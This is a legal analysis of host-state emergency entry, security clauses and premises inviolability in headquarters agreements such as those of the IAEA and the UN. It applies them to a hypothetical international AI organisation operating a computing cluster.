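Section 5 of the Vienna agreement is the provision closest to the situation of an AI cluster, and the New York agreement has no equivalent. It allows the IAEA to operate "research and other technical facilities of any type", which would include a computing centre. All of them need appropriate safeguards, which apparently means ordinary safety measures rather than the IAEA's nuclear inspections. If a facility "might create hazards to health or safety or interfere with property", the IAEA must agree the safeguards with the appropriate Austrian federal, state or municipal authorities.

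The word "might" sets a low threshold, so a site with rooms full of backup batteries and tanks of generator fuel would probably meet it without any argument about AI. Section 5 does not specify who decides whether a facility is hazardous, so a disagreement would go to arbitration under Section 51. Each side chooses one arbitrator, and those two have six months to agree on a third before either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to choose.

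This gives a worried host something close to a veto before a facility opens. If Austria withheld its agreement, the IAEA could not show that it had met the requirement of Section 5 and would open the facility at its own legal risk. The Agency could object that "appropriate" safeguards must be proportionate to the hazard and that Austria has to negotiate in good faith. A tribunal might well accept these arguments, but by then the host would have delayed the opening, which may have been its main aim.

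The host's position is weaker once the facility is running. Section 5 does not authorise officials to enter, order a shutdown or remove equipment, and the rules on consent and property immunity still apply. Austria could reopen the negotiations by arguing that a new hazard, such as a larger battery room, calls for new safeguards. If the Agency switched the machines on in the meantime, Austria could allege a breach and go to arbitration, but it could not send in the police.

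The agreed safeguards could include inspections, a procedure for cutting the power or presumed consent to entry. An emergency-entry clause might thus apply to one building even though the headquarters agreement has none. It would probably be in a technical document that gets less attention from member states than the treaty does. If the founders of an AI organization accepted a provision like Section 5, they would be wise to require their governing body to approve any safeguard that lets the host enter the premises or disconnect the machines.

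A government might worry less about batteries than about what the AI system could do elsewhere, such as help someone make a weapon or break into other people's computers. Section 5 does not expressly limit hazards to the neighbourhood, and a lawyer could argue that breaking into a computer interferes with property. But the drafters in 1957 presumably had radiation, explosions and similar hazards in mind, and the facility itself must create the hazard. The wording is still open enough for a host to make the argument in good faith. A drafter who wants to exclude it should refer to physical hazards at or near the site.

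Austria also has leverage over where the Agency's inviolable premises can be. Under Section 6, the Agency can have technical facilities outside its headquarters area, but it needs a supplemental agreement to make them part of the inviolable seat. The United States has similar leverage, since land and buildings outside the original Manhattan site join the headquarters district only by supplemental agreement. An organization that needed a large site near a power station would have to negotiate the site's status, and the host could ask for an emergency-entry clause in return.

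### Security clauses

A security clause reserves the host's right to take measures for its national security. Article 21 of the European Patent Organisation's 1973 protocol, which Dikker Hupkes quotes, allows each member state to take "all precautions necessary in the interests of its security". Article 21 does not require a fire, an imminent danger or a call to the head of the organization. The protocol also contains an emergency-entry clause, so a host that could not show an emergency might try to rely on Article 21 instead.

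Dikker Hupkes finds other examples in Switzerland's agreements with the International Labour Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization, and in Canada's with the International Civil Aviation Organization. The 1990 Dutch agreement with the International Organization for Migration also has a security clause, although Dikker Hupkes, who quotes it, states that no Dutch headquarters agreement has one. The last sentence of Article 16 preserves the government's right to take all precautionary measures in the interests of its security, regardless of the other provisions, and Article 4 makes the premises inviolable "subject to" Article 16. Dikker Hupkes argues that Article 16 imposes duties on the organization and creates no exception to inviolability. That is plausible for the first part of the article, which deals with cooperation on matters such as policing and inflammable material,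 but less convincing for the last sentence, which concerns the government's rights.

Dikker Hupkes objects mainly that these clauses give the host too much discretion. If a government can set inviolability aside whenever it decides that its security is in danger, inviolability no longer protects the organization from that government. The meaning of "national security" also differs between states and changes with the political climate. Dikker Hupkes therefore calls the clauses an "anomaly" that can seriously threaten the reliability of an organization's privileges, and advises the Netherlands not to adopt more of them. In 1969, a Council of Europe committee accepted that hosts should keep the right to protect their security, but wanted them in principle to consult the organization and take account of its interests.

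The Vienna agreement requires more than consultation. Under Section 47(a), if Austria considers that its security requires precautions affecting any article of the agreement, it must approach the IAEA as rapidly as circumstances allow, and the two then determine the measures "by mutual agreement". The precautions must not prejudice the Agency's independent and proper working. Austria can therefore raise a security concern about the rule on entry, but it cannot rely on Section 47(a) to send officials in against the Agency's wishes. Section 47(b) obliges the Agency to cooperate so that its activities do not harm Austria's security.

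Zoller (1989), in *The National Security of the United States as the Host State*, argues that the vast majority of host states have reserved the right to protect their security. The examples include Swiss agreements with the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization, Italy's with the Food and Agriculture Organization, and Austria's with the IAEA. Security clauses are evidently more common than the word "anomaly" suggests. But at least one of these clauses, Austria's, requires the organization's agreement, so it is poor evidence for a right that the host can exercise alone.

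### The American reservation

The best-documented dispute concerns Section 6 of Public Law 80-357, the law by which Congress approved the New York agreement in August 1947. The section is not in the agreement itself. According to the United Nations' *Statement by the Legal Counsel* (1988), it provides that nothing in the agreement weakens the United States' right "to safeguard its own security" or its full control over which foreign nationals may enter its territory. It makes an exception for the headquarters district, the immediate vicinity and the areas that people must cross to get there.

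The exception plainly limits the right to control aliens, but it is less clear whether it also limits the right to safeguard security. If it does not, the United States could claim that its right to safeguard security covers any measure it thinks necessary, including sending officials into the district. Zoller quotes only the words about security when introducing the sentence.

Both sides usually call the sentence a reservation. Zoller points out that this is a poor name, because a bilateral treaty cannot really have reservations. The other side either accepts the change, which amends the treaty, or refuses it, in which case there is no treaty.

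The dispute has mainly been about visas. It began in 1953, when the United States refused them to several people whom non-governmental organizations wanted to send to a UN council. Stavropoulos (1953), the head of the UN's legal department, argued in *Status of Headquarters*, a memorandum to Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld, that the American claim to have made a reservation was new. When the General Assembly approved the agreement, the American representative had indicated that it involved no reservation. Stavropoulos also warned that if the United States could set aside access to the headquarters under a general right to protect its security, every immunity of the headquarters would be open to "unilateral revocation on security grounds". That would include the rule on entry by officials.

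The two sides reached a working arrangement that year, but accounts of it differ. According to Zoller, the UN had to recognise that the United States could refuse entry on security grounds, and the United States promised to consult the UN first, so the reservation's validity was no longer in dispute. The UN's Legal Counsel disagreed in 1988, after the State Department refused Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), a visa to address the General Assembly. The UN maintained that the agreement contained no such reservation, that the reservation's validity in international law was still disputed, and that the UN had never acquiesced in refusals. It accepted only that the host could exclude a person if there was "clear and convincing evidence" that the person meant to use the trip as a cover for activities against the host's security. The United States had not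 alleged this about Arafat.

Delegates' access to UN meetings in New York remains contentious. Lee (2026), in *US approves visas for top Iranian leaders to attend UN high-level meeting*, reports that the State Department admitted Iran's core delegation in September 2026, citing its obligations as host, even though the United States and Iran were at war. A day earlier, it had refused visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and his delegation.

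Another dispute in the 1980s concerned the PLO's observer mission to the UN in New York. The Anti-Terrorism Act of 1987 made it unlawful for the PLO to keep an office in the United States. The Secretary-General recounts what followed in the UN's written statement, which appears in the International Court of Justice's *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21*. The UN wanted the dispute to go to arbitration under Section 21 of the headquarters agreement, and on 2 March 1988 the General Assembly asked the Court whether the United States had to take part. Nine days later the American mission told the Secretary-General that the Attorney General had to close the office "irrespective of any obligations" under the agreement.

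The dispute ended before any arbitration took place, when Judge Palmieri of the federal district court in New York ruled for the PLO and the Justice Department did not appeal. According to Zoller, the government's lawyer had conceded there was no evidence that the mission had misused its position, and the judge held that this defeated the argument based on the reservation. The PLO's office was outside the headquarters district, so the case did not test Section 9. But it suggests that an American court would expect some evidence of a threat before accepting a security argument.

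Zoller defends the reservation but also limits it. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' obligations under the Charter prevail over those in other treaties, and Article 105 gives the UN the privileges necessary for its purposes. Zoller concludes that the United States can use the reservation to restrict only those privileges that go beyond what is necessary. Even on visas, Zoller finds it almost impossible to prove that a visit of a few hours threatens national security, and calls the American right to block transit to the headquarters "quasi-unenforceable".

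Zoller's examples concern people and missions, but the argument also applies to buildings. If an organization needs closed premises to work independently, as Dikker Hupkes argues, then inviolability is a necessary privilege, and the United States could not use the reservation to suspend it. The United States might answer that a short, supervised entry would not stop the UN from doing its work. That answer is somewhat persuasive for a bomb search, but hardly persuasive for occupying the building or removing equipment that the UN uses every day.

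An AI organization outside the UN could not rely on Article 105, which protects only the UN. Its founders would have to write the limit on entry into the headquarters agreement. They could copy the mutual-agreement requirement from Section 47 of the Vienna agreement, and they should have the host's parliament approve the headquarters agreement without adding conditions.

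## What the drafting records show

The New York and Vienna agreements do not presume consent to entry in an emergency. Their wording alone does not show whether the negotiators rejected such a rule or never considered it, but the UN's own account of the New York talks gives part of the answer. The records are fuller for embassies and other state premises, because governments and their legal experts argued repeatedly between 1955 and 1969 about whether a fire crew could enter them without permission. Opponents of an exception mostly feared that local authorities would decide for themselves what counted as an emergency.

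### An exception in the first draft

In 1952 the UN General Assembly asked the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that drafts treaties, to codify the law on diplomats. Yugoslavia had proposed the work, complaining that violations of diplomatic immunity had become more frequent. The Commission appointed the Swedish jurist Emil Sandström to write a first draft.

Article 12 of the draft in Sandström's *Diplomatic Intercourse and Immunities* (1955) would have let local officials enter an embassy without the ambassador's consent in an "extreme emergency". They could enter only to remove "a grave and imminent danger to human life, public health or property" or to safeguard the security of the state, and they had to get authorisation from their own foreign ministry if possible.

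Sandström's draft was much more generous to the local authorities than most clauses in headquarters agreements. It would have let them enter even if they had reached the ambassador and been refused. Asking the foreign ministry might have restrained an overzealous police chief, but it would not have protected the embassy from the government itself. The draft also combined an emergency-entry clause with a security clause, which would have helped a government that regarded the embassy's own work as the emergency. In one respect, the draft protected the diplomatic bag better than the building. Officials with very serious grounds to open a bag would have needed the foreign ministry's consent and would have had to open it in front of a representative of the embassy.

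The exception had disappeared by 1957. The final version, in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Intercourse and Immunities with commentaries* (1958), barred local officials from entering a diplomatic mission without the consent of its head, normally the ambassador. According to the commentary, the host state must prevent its officials from entering "for any official purpose whatsoever".

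The commentary discusses road widening but not fires. The Commission thought that if a city needed part of an embassy's land for public works, the embassy's government should cooperate. It described this duty as only a moral one and left it out of the article because readers might mistake it for an exception to inviolability. Given this caution, the Commission probably did not expect anyone to read an unwritten right of entry into the same article.

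### The Vienna conference of 1961

States negotiated the final treaty at a conference in Vienna, where a committee of all the delegations debated the article on 20 March 1961. Ireland and Japan proposed an extra paragraph for emergencies. According to the United Nations record of the morning meeting, the Irish delegate said it was limited to exceptional circumstances and to measures "essential for the protection of life and property". The delegate gave the example of a fire in a building near the embassy while the ambassador was away.

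Mexico proposed a weaker rule, under which the head of the mission "shall" cooperate with the local authorities in a fire, epidemic or other extreme emergency. The Mexican delegate later explained that nothing in this text authorised entry without consent. An ambassador who turned away a fire crew would have breached the treaty, but the crew would still have had to stay outside. The fire-regulation proviso in the New York agreement similarly binds the occupant but gives the authorities no right to enter.

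The Israeli delegate supported the principle of the Mexican text, arguing that a danger inside an embassy could threaten local people as well as diplomats, and that a small state might find the danger especially hard to deal with if the embassy belonged to a great power. Israel also suggested leaving the article unchanged and recording an understanding that embassies had a special duty to cooperate.

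Most of the other speakers opposed any exception. The Soviet delegate, Grigory Tunkin, accepted that embassies might abuse their inviolability, but thought it more dangerous to let the local government judge whether circumstances were exceptional enough to justify entry. He also pointed out that the Commission had already rejected such proposals. Argentina's delegate objected to the Irish–Japanese text for the same reason, and added that embassies most needed inviolability in times of public danger. That argument is more persuasive for a riot or a coup than for a kitchen fire, but the proposal covered emergencies in general.

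In the afternoon session, recorded in the United Nations' *22nd meeting of the Committee of the Whole* (1961), Spain's delegate also opposed the Irish–Japanese paragraph, warning that it would in effect nullify the whole article. Ireland and Japan then withdrew it and supported the Mexican text. The conference therefore never voted on an emergency exception for embassies, but the sponsors had good reason to expect defeat.

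Only the Tunisian delegate openly regretted the withdrawal. The delegate argued that if a fire broke out and nobody could reach the ambassador or any other responsible member of the mission, letting the building burn would be contrary to the principle of inviolability.

Romania's delegate gave the most direct warning, that minor mishaps might sometimes serve as "a pretext to enter diplomatic premises". Iran's delegate thought that exceptions for events such as fires and epidemics could lead to abuse. Both preferred to rely on ambassadors' good sense. The French delegate found it inconceivable that an ambassador would refuse to take measures against an epidemic, though the ambassador might insist that embassy staff carry them out.

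These arguments don't address Tunisia's example, in which the ambassador cannot be found, because they concern an ambassador who might refuse entry. The Portuguese delegate came closest to answering it, arguing that exceptional situations were too rare to justify weakening a universally accepted principle. That may be true for a single embassy, but the argument is less reassuring for a building full of batteries and electrical equipment.

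Canada's delegate gave the example of a sudden fire in an embassy that occupied one or two floors of a city block and put the whole block at risk. The delegation had considered proposing an amendment but worried that any wording might go too far. It instead stated its understanding that governments should read the article so that their embassies would not "unduly prevent legitimate remedial measures in a genuine public emergency". Canada thought an amendment might be unnecessary if the record showed that the committee accepted this view.

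India's delegate fully supported this interpretation, but Turkey's delegate held that even in an emergency the authorities should not enter without permission. The record therefore does not show the agreement Canada wanted. Canada's statement was also mainly about what an embassy should allow, and it did not clearly give a fire officer the right to break down the door when nobody answered.

Mexico eventually agreed not to press for a vote on its text, on the understanding that nobody doubted the duties of ambassadors and their staff. Its delegate gave the example of an embassy in an apartment building, which would have to cooperate during a fire to save lives and property. Czechoslovakia's delegate had already objected that this was a moral duty and did not belong in a legal code. The committee then adopted the article by 68 votes to none, with 2 abstentions. The adopted text became Article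 22 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, and the article has no exception for fire.

The debate shows that states deliberately left out an emergency exception, several of them because a government might misuse it. But few delegates wanted fire crews to stand by while an embassy burned, and most expected the ambassador to let them in. A host that entered an embassy during a real fire could quote Canada and Mexico in its defence. It would find much less support if it entered after a minor incident and stayed to look around.

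### Consulates and special missions

Article 31(2) of the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations lets officials assume that the head of a consulate consents to their entry in a fire or other disaster that requires prompt protective action. States included this exception for consulates two years after leaving it out for embassies, so it is difficult to argue that they regarded it as too obvious to write down.

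Special missions are temporary delegations that one state sends to another for a particular task. In 1967 the Commission included an emergency exception in its draft on these missions at the request of some governments, although several of its members thought the exception might lead to abuses. Argentina then proposed a stricter version in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, which adopted it in 1968 by 48 votes to 5, with 29 abstentions.

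Argentina's version allowed officials to assume consent only in a fire or other disaster that "seriously endangers public safety", and only if they had been unable to get express consent from the head of the special mission or, in some cases, from the ambassador. A fire that threatened only the mission's own papers would probably not have met the first requirement.

In 1961 Argentina's delegate had opposed any exception, partly because the local government would decide alone when to use it. The new wording partly met that objection. It didn't specify who judged the danger, but it gave the head of the mission a chance to answer first and set a threshold that a minor mishap could not easily reach. The Iran–US Claims Tribunal's 1990 agreement combines a contact condition much like Argentina's with the trigger from the consular convention, which suggests that its drafters had both models in mind.

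### Delegations to international organizations

In 1969 the Commission was drafting rules for permanent missions, the offices that states keep at organizations such as the UN. This work preceded the 1975 convention on the representation of states at international organizations. The rules concerned the missions' premises rather than the organizations' own, but both had the same host state and raised the same problem of entry during a fire.

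The International Law Commission's drafting committee had copied the embassy article, with no exception for emergencies. Its chairman, Jorge Castañeda, moved to add Argentina's clause. The Commission's *Summary record of the 1015th meeting* (1969) sets out the arguments that followed, which were more practical than those at Vienna. Commission members spoke as individual experts, not for their governments.

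Castañeda argued that a fire in a permanent mission put more people at risk than one in an embassy, because a mission usually shared a building with other offices, while an embassy was often a house surrounded by a garden. Another member, Richard Kearney, pointed out that staff lived in apartment houses and that the head of the mission, whose permission the host would need, might be several miles away. Taslim Elias thought that an article without the clause would contradict itself, because it would require the host to protect the premises while denying it the means to do so. Dikker Hupkes later described the same tension in headquarters agreements, but did not accept that a duty to protect implies a right to enter.

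Milan Bartoš defended the embassy article at Vienna as Yugoslavia's delegate. Eight years later he supported an express exception for permanent missions, because embassies generally had a building to themselves and permanent missions did not. By that reasoning, an AI cluster on its own fenced site would resemble an embassy more than a permanent mission, and the case for letting the host enter would be weaker. The case would be stronger if the site were beside a town or shared a power station with one.

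The members also disagreed about where to put the exception. Constantin Eustathiades had suggested explaining in the commentary that the article did not cover force majeure (overwhelming events outside anyone's control). Castañeda replied that a commentary could help to interpret a rule but could never replace one. If the Commission wanted officials to be able to assume consent, he said, "it must say so". Bartoš and Elias agreed, because the commentary would lose its force once states had adopted the treaty. This exchange is probably the best evidence in the records that drafters thought a treaty had to provide for presumed consent expressly.

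The Hungarian member Endre Ustor opposed the clause. He thought that such emergencies were extremely rare and that a general treaty did not need to cover every case. If one occurred, in his view, the host and the mission could rely on good faith and on the general principle that normal rules give way in cases of extreme necessity. His position is an early example of the view, which Dikker Hupkes rejects, that some emergency entry is lawful even without a clause. It also weakens any argument that everyone who voted against an exception meant to forbid entry in every fire.

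Eustathiades was willing to accept Argentina's clause but worried that its threshold was too high. If officials had to wait for a serious danger to public safety, they might fail to act on a disaster that was less obviously serious. A high threshold creates this risk, which would be considerable at a computing site.

Shabtai Rosenne pointed out that a permanent mission might share its rooms with an embassy or a consulate, which would make it unclear whose consent the host needed. José María Ruda gave the example of Argentina's mission to the IAEA in Vienna, which shared premises with Argentina's embassy and consulate. The embassy and consulate were subject to different rules on emergency entry. An AI organization that shared a data centre with a national laboratory or a private company could face a similar problem, so its headquarters agreement should specify which rooms are its premises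 and who can admit a fire crew to the shared ones.

Most of the members who spoke supported an exception in the article itself. But two, Erik Castrén and Ruda, wanted to include it partly so that governments could comment on it. Their support came during drafting and cannot show what states finally agreed to in 1975.

### What negotiators wrote for organizations

All these debates concerned the premises of states. They show how lawyers and governments thought about emergency entry in those years, but they cannot determine what "consent" means in a different treaty between different parties, such as the 1947 agreement between the UN and the United States.

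The fear that a host will use an emergency as a pretext for entry applies at least as strongly to organizations as to embassies. Dikker Hupkes attributes the success of diplomatic immunity to reciprocity, because a government that breaks into a foreign embassy puts its own embassies at risk. An international organization hosts no embassies, so it cannot respond in kind. Its member states could retaliate on its behalf, but only if they agreed to.

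For the New York agreement, the best record is a report that the Secretary-General sent to the General Assembly in September 1947, before the Assembly approved the text. The negotiators had started from a draft of June 1946, written for a large site some distance from any big city. According to the report, the draft needed extensive revision because the site chosen was a small area in the middle of New York.

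During that revision, the negotiators added the fire-regulation proviso at the request of the American side. They "very slightly modified" the section on the UN's power to make its own regulations so that it would not conflict with the reasonable application of American fire regulations. They dealt with the mains and sewers under the site separately, by writing the annex on passes for utility workers.

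The American negotiators were therefore thinking about fire and were willing to ask for changes, but the change they obtained concerned whose fire code applied, not access to the premises. The report supports the narrow reading of the proviso, and it carries some weight because the member states had it when they approved the agreement.

The Secretary-General's report summarises changes to a draft, not every proposal from either side, so it does not show that the negotiators considered presumed consent and refused it. The report describes the talks as extremely cordial and attributes the main delay to a disagreement about rights of residence in the United States. Entry during a fire was apparently not a major dispute. Perhaps both sides assumed that the UN would call the fire department and let it in.

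By 2002 some states were asking for presumed consent on behalf of their own organization. Before the International Criminal Court negotiated its headquarters agreement with the Netherlands, the Assembly of States Parties, which represents the Court's members, approved the *Basic principles governing a headquarters agreement*. Under these principles, Dutch officials would need the Court's permission to enter, but the agreement would presume consent to "any necessary entry" in a fire or other emergency that required prompt protective action.

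The Assembly limited this clause with other provisions. The premises were to be under the Court's control and authority, and the host had to ensure that the Court did not lose any part of them without consenting. The Court's property was to be immune from search, seizure and other interference, with no exception for emergencies. The host would send police to keep order on the premises only if the Court asked for them. Under these principles, a fire crew could have entered without waiting for an answer, but the emergency would not have entitled the host to keep the building or anything in it.

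The principles contained neither a contact condition nor imminence wording, but the 2007 agreement has both. The negotiators may have followed a precedent in adding them, even though the result looks like a bargain in which each side gained something. The Assembly had told them to draw on the experience of the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and the Yugoslavia tribunal's agreement with the Netherlands already contained both.

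Another principle may have helped the Court obtain the contact condition. It required that the Court be treated no less favourably than any other international organization or tribunal in the Netherlands. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the Permanent Court of Arbitration already had contact conditions, so the Court could argue that it should have one too. The founders of an AI organization could approve similar principles before they start talks with a host. They would do well to include the contact condition from the beginning, especially if the host has no earlier agreements of this kind that they could cite as precedent.

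## How broadly the clauses can be read

If a host and an organization disagreed about an emergency entry, they would argue mainly about the wording of their own agreement. Entry clauses are loose enough for a fire crew to act quickly, and a host could stretch some of them to cover a crime or a cyberattack. But the rules on property, archives and possession stay in force while officials are inside, so even a broad reading of an entry clause gives the host little right to search, take or keep anything.

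### The rules of interpretation

Lawyers interpret treaties under rules set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They read the text in good faith, give its terms their ordinary meaning, and take account of the context (chiefly the rest of the agreement) and of the treaty's object and purpose. They also consider what the parties later did under the treaty, if it shows that the parties agreed on its meaning. Lawyers turn to drafting records last, either to confirm a meaning or to settle it if the other steps leave the text ambiguous or lead to an absurd result. The convention covers only treaties between states, but tribunals generally apply the same rules to treaties with international organizations.

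These rules do not require a narrow reading of exceptions. An organization that argues for a narrow reading of an emergency-entry clause therefore has to find support in the clause's wording, context or purpose. It can't rely only on the fact that the clause is an exception to inviolability.

An organization's own practice can help in interpreting a clause. In its advisory opinion on Israel's obligations in the occupied Palestinian territory (United Nations, 2025), the International Court of Justice relied partly on the UN's long-standing practice to interpret the organization's 1946 convention on privileges. *The Practice of the United Nations, the Specialized Agencies* (1967), a study the UN Secretariat wrote for the International Law Commission, records that practice in detail. It sets out the UN's legal positions, which a host state need not share.

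### Fire "or other emergency"

These clauses usually apply when a fire or other emergency requires prompt protective action. An organization might argue that the general word "emergency" takes its scope from the specific word "fire" before it, and so covers only similar physical dangers, such as a flood, a gas leak or an explosion. A host would reply that "emergency" ordinarily means any sudden and serious danger.

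The organization's argument works best when a clause lists several examples with something in common. When fire is the only example, a reader cannot tell whether it matters that fires are physical, that they spread, or that they threaten the neighbours. The rest of the phrase provides a better test. The event must call for prompt protective action and, since the clause is about entry, someone must have to take that action inside the building. On this reading, a bomb threat or a heart attack can qualify, although neither is much like a fire, but a danger that has existed for years does not.

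A gunman in the lobby is an emergency on any reading of the clauses, but a theft discovered a week later is not. The difficult cases are crimes in progress that put nobody in physical danger, such as an employee copying confidential files. The host could argue that prompt action would protect the victim. But headquarters agreements normally deal with crime in separate provisions, which let the head of the organization call in the police and forbid the organization to shelter fugitives. The power to call in the police would have little purpose if the emergency clause already let them enter for any crime in progress.

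UN practice supports the same reading. In 1949 the United States asked the UN to admit New York officials to the headquarters site during construction. According to the UN Secretariat, the request listed the pursuit of criminals, entry "in case of disaster" and safety inspections as separate matters. In 1956 the UN's lawyers advised its regional commission in Bangkok that Thai police could investigate a theft in the commission's offices only if the commission's Executive Secretary authorised them to enter. A crime should therefore trigger an ordinary emergency-entry clause only if it also creates an immediate danger that the authorities must deal with on the spot. The Monterotondo agreement is broader because it expressly mentions crime.

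A cyberattack on the organization's computers rarely requires officials to enter, even though most people would call it an emergency. The organization's engineers can disconnect the machines, and outside experts can advise by phone. If the attackers disable the cooling or the fire suppression system, the physical danger could meet the test.

A harder case is an attack launched from inside the premises, in which the organization's computers are disrupting a hospital or a power grid. The host has a good argument for entry, because the harm is continuing and can be stopped from inside the building. The organization would answer that the clause exists to reconcile inviolability with the host's duty to protect the premises, so the danger must be to the premises or to people in or near them. ECMWF's Bonn agreement supports that answer, because it refers to an accident "at the ECMWF Premises" and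 its next paragraph deals with protecting the premises from fire or other accidents. The narrow reading is therefore stronger in Bonn, and probably wherever the trigger is a "disaster". Where the word is "emergency", the question is open, and the parties should settle it when they draft the agreement.

Disease raises a similar problem. Paramedics who come for a patient and specialists who remove a leaking biological sample are taking prompt protective action, but quarantine inspections are usually slower and more routine. The IAEA's *Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Republic of Austria* (1957) has no emergency-entry clause and deals with disease largely through regulation. Sanitary rules apply inside the building, and Section 27 preserves the reasonable application of quarantine and health regulations to people travelling to the Agency. Neither provision gives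 health officials a right to enter.

The word "emergency" implies that something has changed, so a machine that the host considers dangerous is not an emergency merely because the danger is great. A government that has spent six months negotiating over a known hazard would need a new fact, such as a crack in a cooling pipe or a test result showing that a safety system has failed, before it could call the hazard an emergency. Without one, the host's proper course is to negotiate or go to arbitration.

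### Who judges, and how closely a tribunal would look

If a clause does not specify who decides whether there is an emergency, a host would argue that its officials at the scene decide, and that a tribunal should overturn their decision only if they acted in bad faith. The organization would answer that the treaty makes an emergency a condition of entry, so a tribunal must determine for itself whether there was one.

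The organization has the better textual argument, because ordinary emergency-entry clauses do not mention the host state's own opinion. Drafters can include such wording when they want it, as they did in the security clause of the Vienna agreement, which applies when Austria considers that its security requires precautions.

Dikker Hupkes is right that a tribunal should presume the authorities judged adequately, because it would be reviewing a decision they made in minutes. That presumption suits questions of fact better than questions of law, since a fire officer is an expert on whether smoke means fire but not on whether a leak of confidential data is an "emergency" under a treaty.

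The 2025 advisory opinion favours the organization more. Two participants had argued that security concerns, and doubts about the neutrality of the UN's agency for Palestine refugees, could justify limiting the UN's immunities. The Court replied that a state must raise such concerns through existing dispute-settlement procedures and must not disregard its obligations "based solely on its unilateral assessment". The Court also held that the UN determines whether a building is still UN premises, and that states may set its decision aside only for "the most compelling reasons".

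The Court and Dikker Hupkes seem to favour opposite sides because they were answering different questions. Both presumptions favour the side with more expertise, since an organization knows best which buildings it uses and a fire brigade usually knows best whether a building is burning. At an AI cluster, the organization's engineers might know far more than any official about whether a machine was out of control, and a tribunal would then have less reason to defer to the host.

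The opinion is a limited precedent. It concerned the UN's rights under the UN Charter and the 1946 convention, and the Court expressly left the immunities of other organizations unaffected. It also did not interpret an emergency-entry clause, which gives the host a treaty basis for acting initially on its own assessment.

Deference should also decrease with time. Officials who break down a door after three minutes deserve more latitude than officials who decide on the third day to stay another day, because by then they can consult. The Court repeated in 2025 that when a state and the UN disagree, their duty to cooperate requires them to consult and negotiate, a principle it took from a 1980 opinion about a World Health Organization office in Egypt.

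### How much evidence "reasonable cause" needs

Under imminence wording, officials must actually believe that there is an emergency or soon will be, and must have grounds for that belief. "Believe" also suggests a higher standard than "suspect", a distinction English-speaking courts often draw in cases about police powers.

Any credible report would be enough to justify entry under a broad reading, while a narrow reading would require specific facts pointing to an emergency on the particular premises in the near future. The words "about to occur" support the narrow reading on timing, so even a scientifically sound forecast that a facility will probably have a serious accident within the year does not meet the condition.

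The clauses are better read as requiring an amount of evidence that depends on how bad the danger would be and what the officials propose to do about it. Suppose an anonymous caller says there is a bomb in the basement. Most such calls are hoaxes, but the possible harm is grave and searching the basement for a bomb takes little time, so the police would probably have reasonable cause to enter. The same call would not justify removing the computers from the second floor.

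Officials must also consider evidence against their belief. If the duty engineer tells them that every sensor is normal and offers the camera feed, a belief that was reasonable ten minutes earlier may no longer be. Officials who could easily have phoned but didn't would find it harder to defend their belief afterwards. So even the Bonn clause, which has no contact condition, may in practice require a call when there is time for one.

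A host that refused to disclose the intelligence report behind its belief would risk losing the case, because international tribunals usually expect a party that relies on a fact to prove it. The presumption in favour of the authorities might help the host, but it makes most sense for a fire brigade with a log of alarms and calls, and would be a weak substitute for evidence that only the government has seen.

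### When the head of the organization refuses

For the two criminal courts, host authorities may not enter if the person entitled to give consent refuses. Whether a refusal bars entry is harder to determine for clauses without a contact condition. One such clause, in the European Patent Organisation's protocol (reprinted online as IPPT's *Article 1*), provides that consent "shall be assumed" in a fire or other disaster. The 1963 consular convention provides only that consent "may" be assumed.

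A host that wanted to enter despite a refusal by the organization's head would rely on the word "shall". If officials must assume consent, the law treats the head as having agreed, whatever the head actually says. The drafters could have added a condition about contacting the head and chose not to. The organization would reply that people presume only what they do not know, so consent cannot be presumed once the head has answered. Drafters who mean to override a refusal can permit entry without consent, as Sandström did for embassies in 1955.

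The organization's reading is stronger, though less clearly so where the clause uses "shall". It still gives some effect to the absence of a contact condition, because officials do not have to try to contact the head before entering and must respect a refusal only if they receive one. It also fits the purpose of basing the clause on consent, which is to leave the organization in control of its premises.

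The main objection is that a fire can spread to people who never agreed to the arrangement. A head who refuses entry to the fire brigade while a fire threatens neighbouring apartments is probably violating the organization's own duties. In Vienna, for example, Section 11 of the IAEA agreement obliges the Agency to take all reasonable steps to prevent the use of its buildings from harming the amenities of the neighbourhood. But such a breach does not turn the refusal into consent, so a host that enters anyway needs another justification, most likely the plea of necessity.

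Two practical points limit the problem. Only someone with authority to consent can validly refuse, so a guard who says no has not refused on the organization's behalf. The head of the organization may also consent on conditions, for example by admitting a crew to the battery hall if an engineer goes with it. The officials then have actual consent and must keep to its terms, because the general rule in agreements such as the Bonn agreement allows entry only under conditions that the head approves. If the fire spreads to another hall, they can ask for consent to enter that hall too.

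### Relief and investigation

Dikker Hupkes reads the clause as covering only what is necessary to deal with the emergency. A host might argue for a broader reading, in which a clause permitting "entry" lets its fire service do everything it would do at any other building, including finding out who caused the fire. But the clause presumes consent because an event requires protective action, so the narrower reading is better.

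Protective action still includes forcing internal doors, ordering people out, and cutting the power to a burning room. Responders can also look for the source of a gas leak or for embers behind a wall, since the danger continues until they find it. Collecting evidence for a prosecution has a different purpose and needs separate consent.

The UN drew this distinction in 1949, when the United States wanted its officials to be able to enter immediately after a disaster to bring assistance and investigate. In his reply, which the UN Secretariat reproduces, the Secretary-General welcomed immediate entry for relief but asked for immediate notice of any investigation so that a UN representative could take part from the beginning. The arrangement was temporary and covered parts of the site that the UN had not yet occupied, so it is only modest evidence of what would be acceptable in a working headquarters.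 But if the UN wanted separate terms for an investigation on a building site, it is unlikely to have accepted weaker terms for its offices.

Even actual consent to an investigation can be controversial. In 1952 and 1953 the Secretary-General let American officials fingerprint American staff in the UN building and interview them in their offices. Some delegates objected that the host should not use the UN's premises to enforce its own laws and regulations. It would therefore be strange to read a clause about fires as permitting such investigations.

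The American government has taken a strict view of searches. In 1974, after the Washington police arrested an employee of the Organization of American States on firearms charges, the organization asked the State Department to confirm that its premises were inviolable. In a reply kept in the World Bank archive folder *Immunities and Powers of the Bank and its members, Articles of Agreement*, Horace Shamwell, a State Department lawyer, wrote that it would be improper for police to try to enter the premises for a search without the organization's prior authorization. But he left it to the courts to decide whether the officers had violated the premises and, if so, whether that made any seizure void. An organization therefore cannot be sure that a court will exclude evidence from an unlawful search.

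### Property, archives and possession

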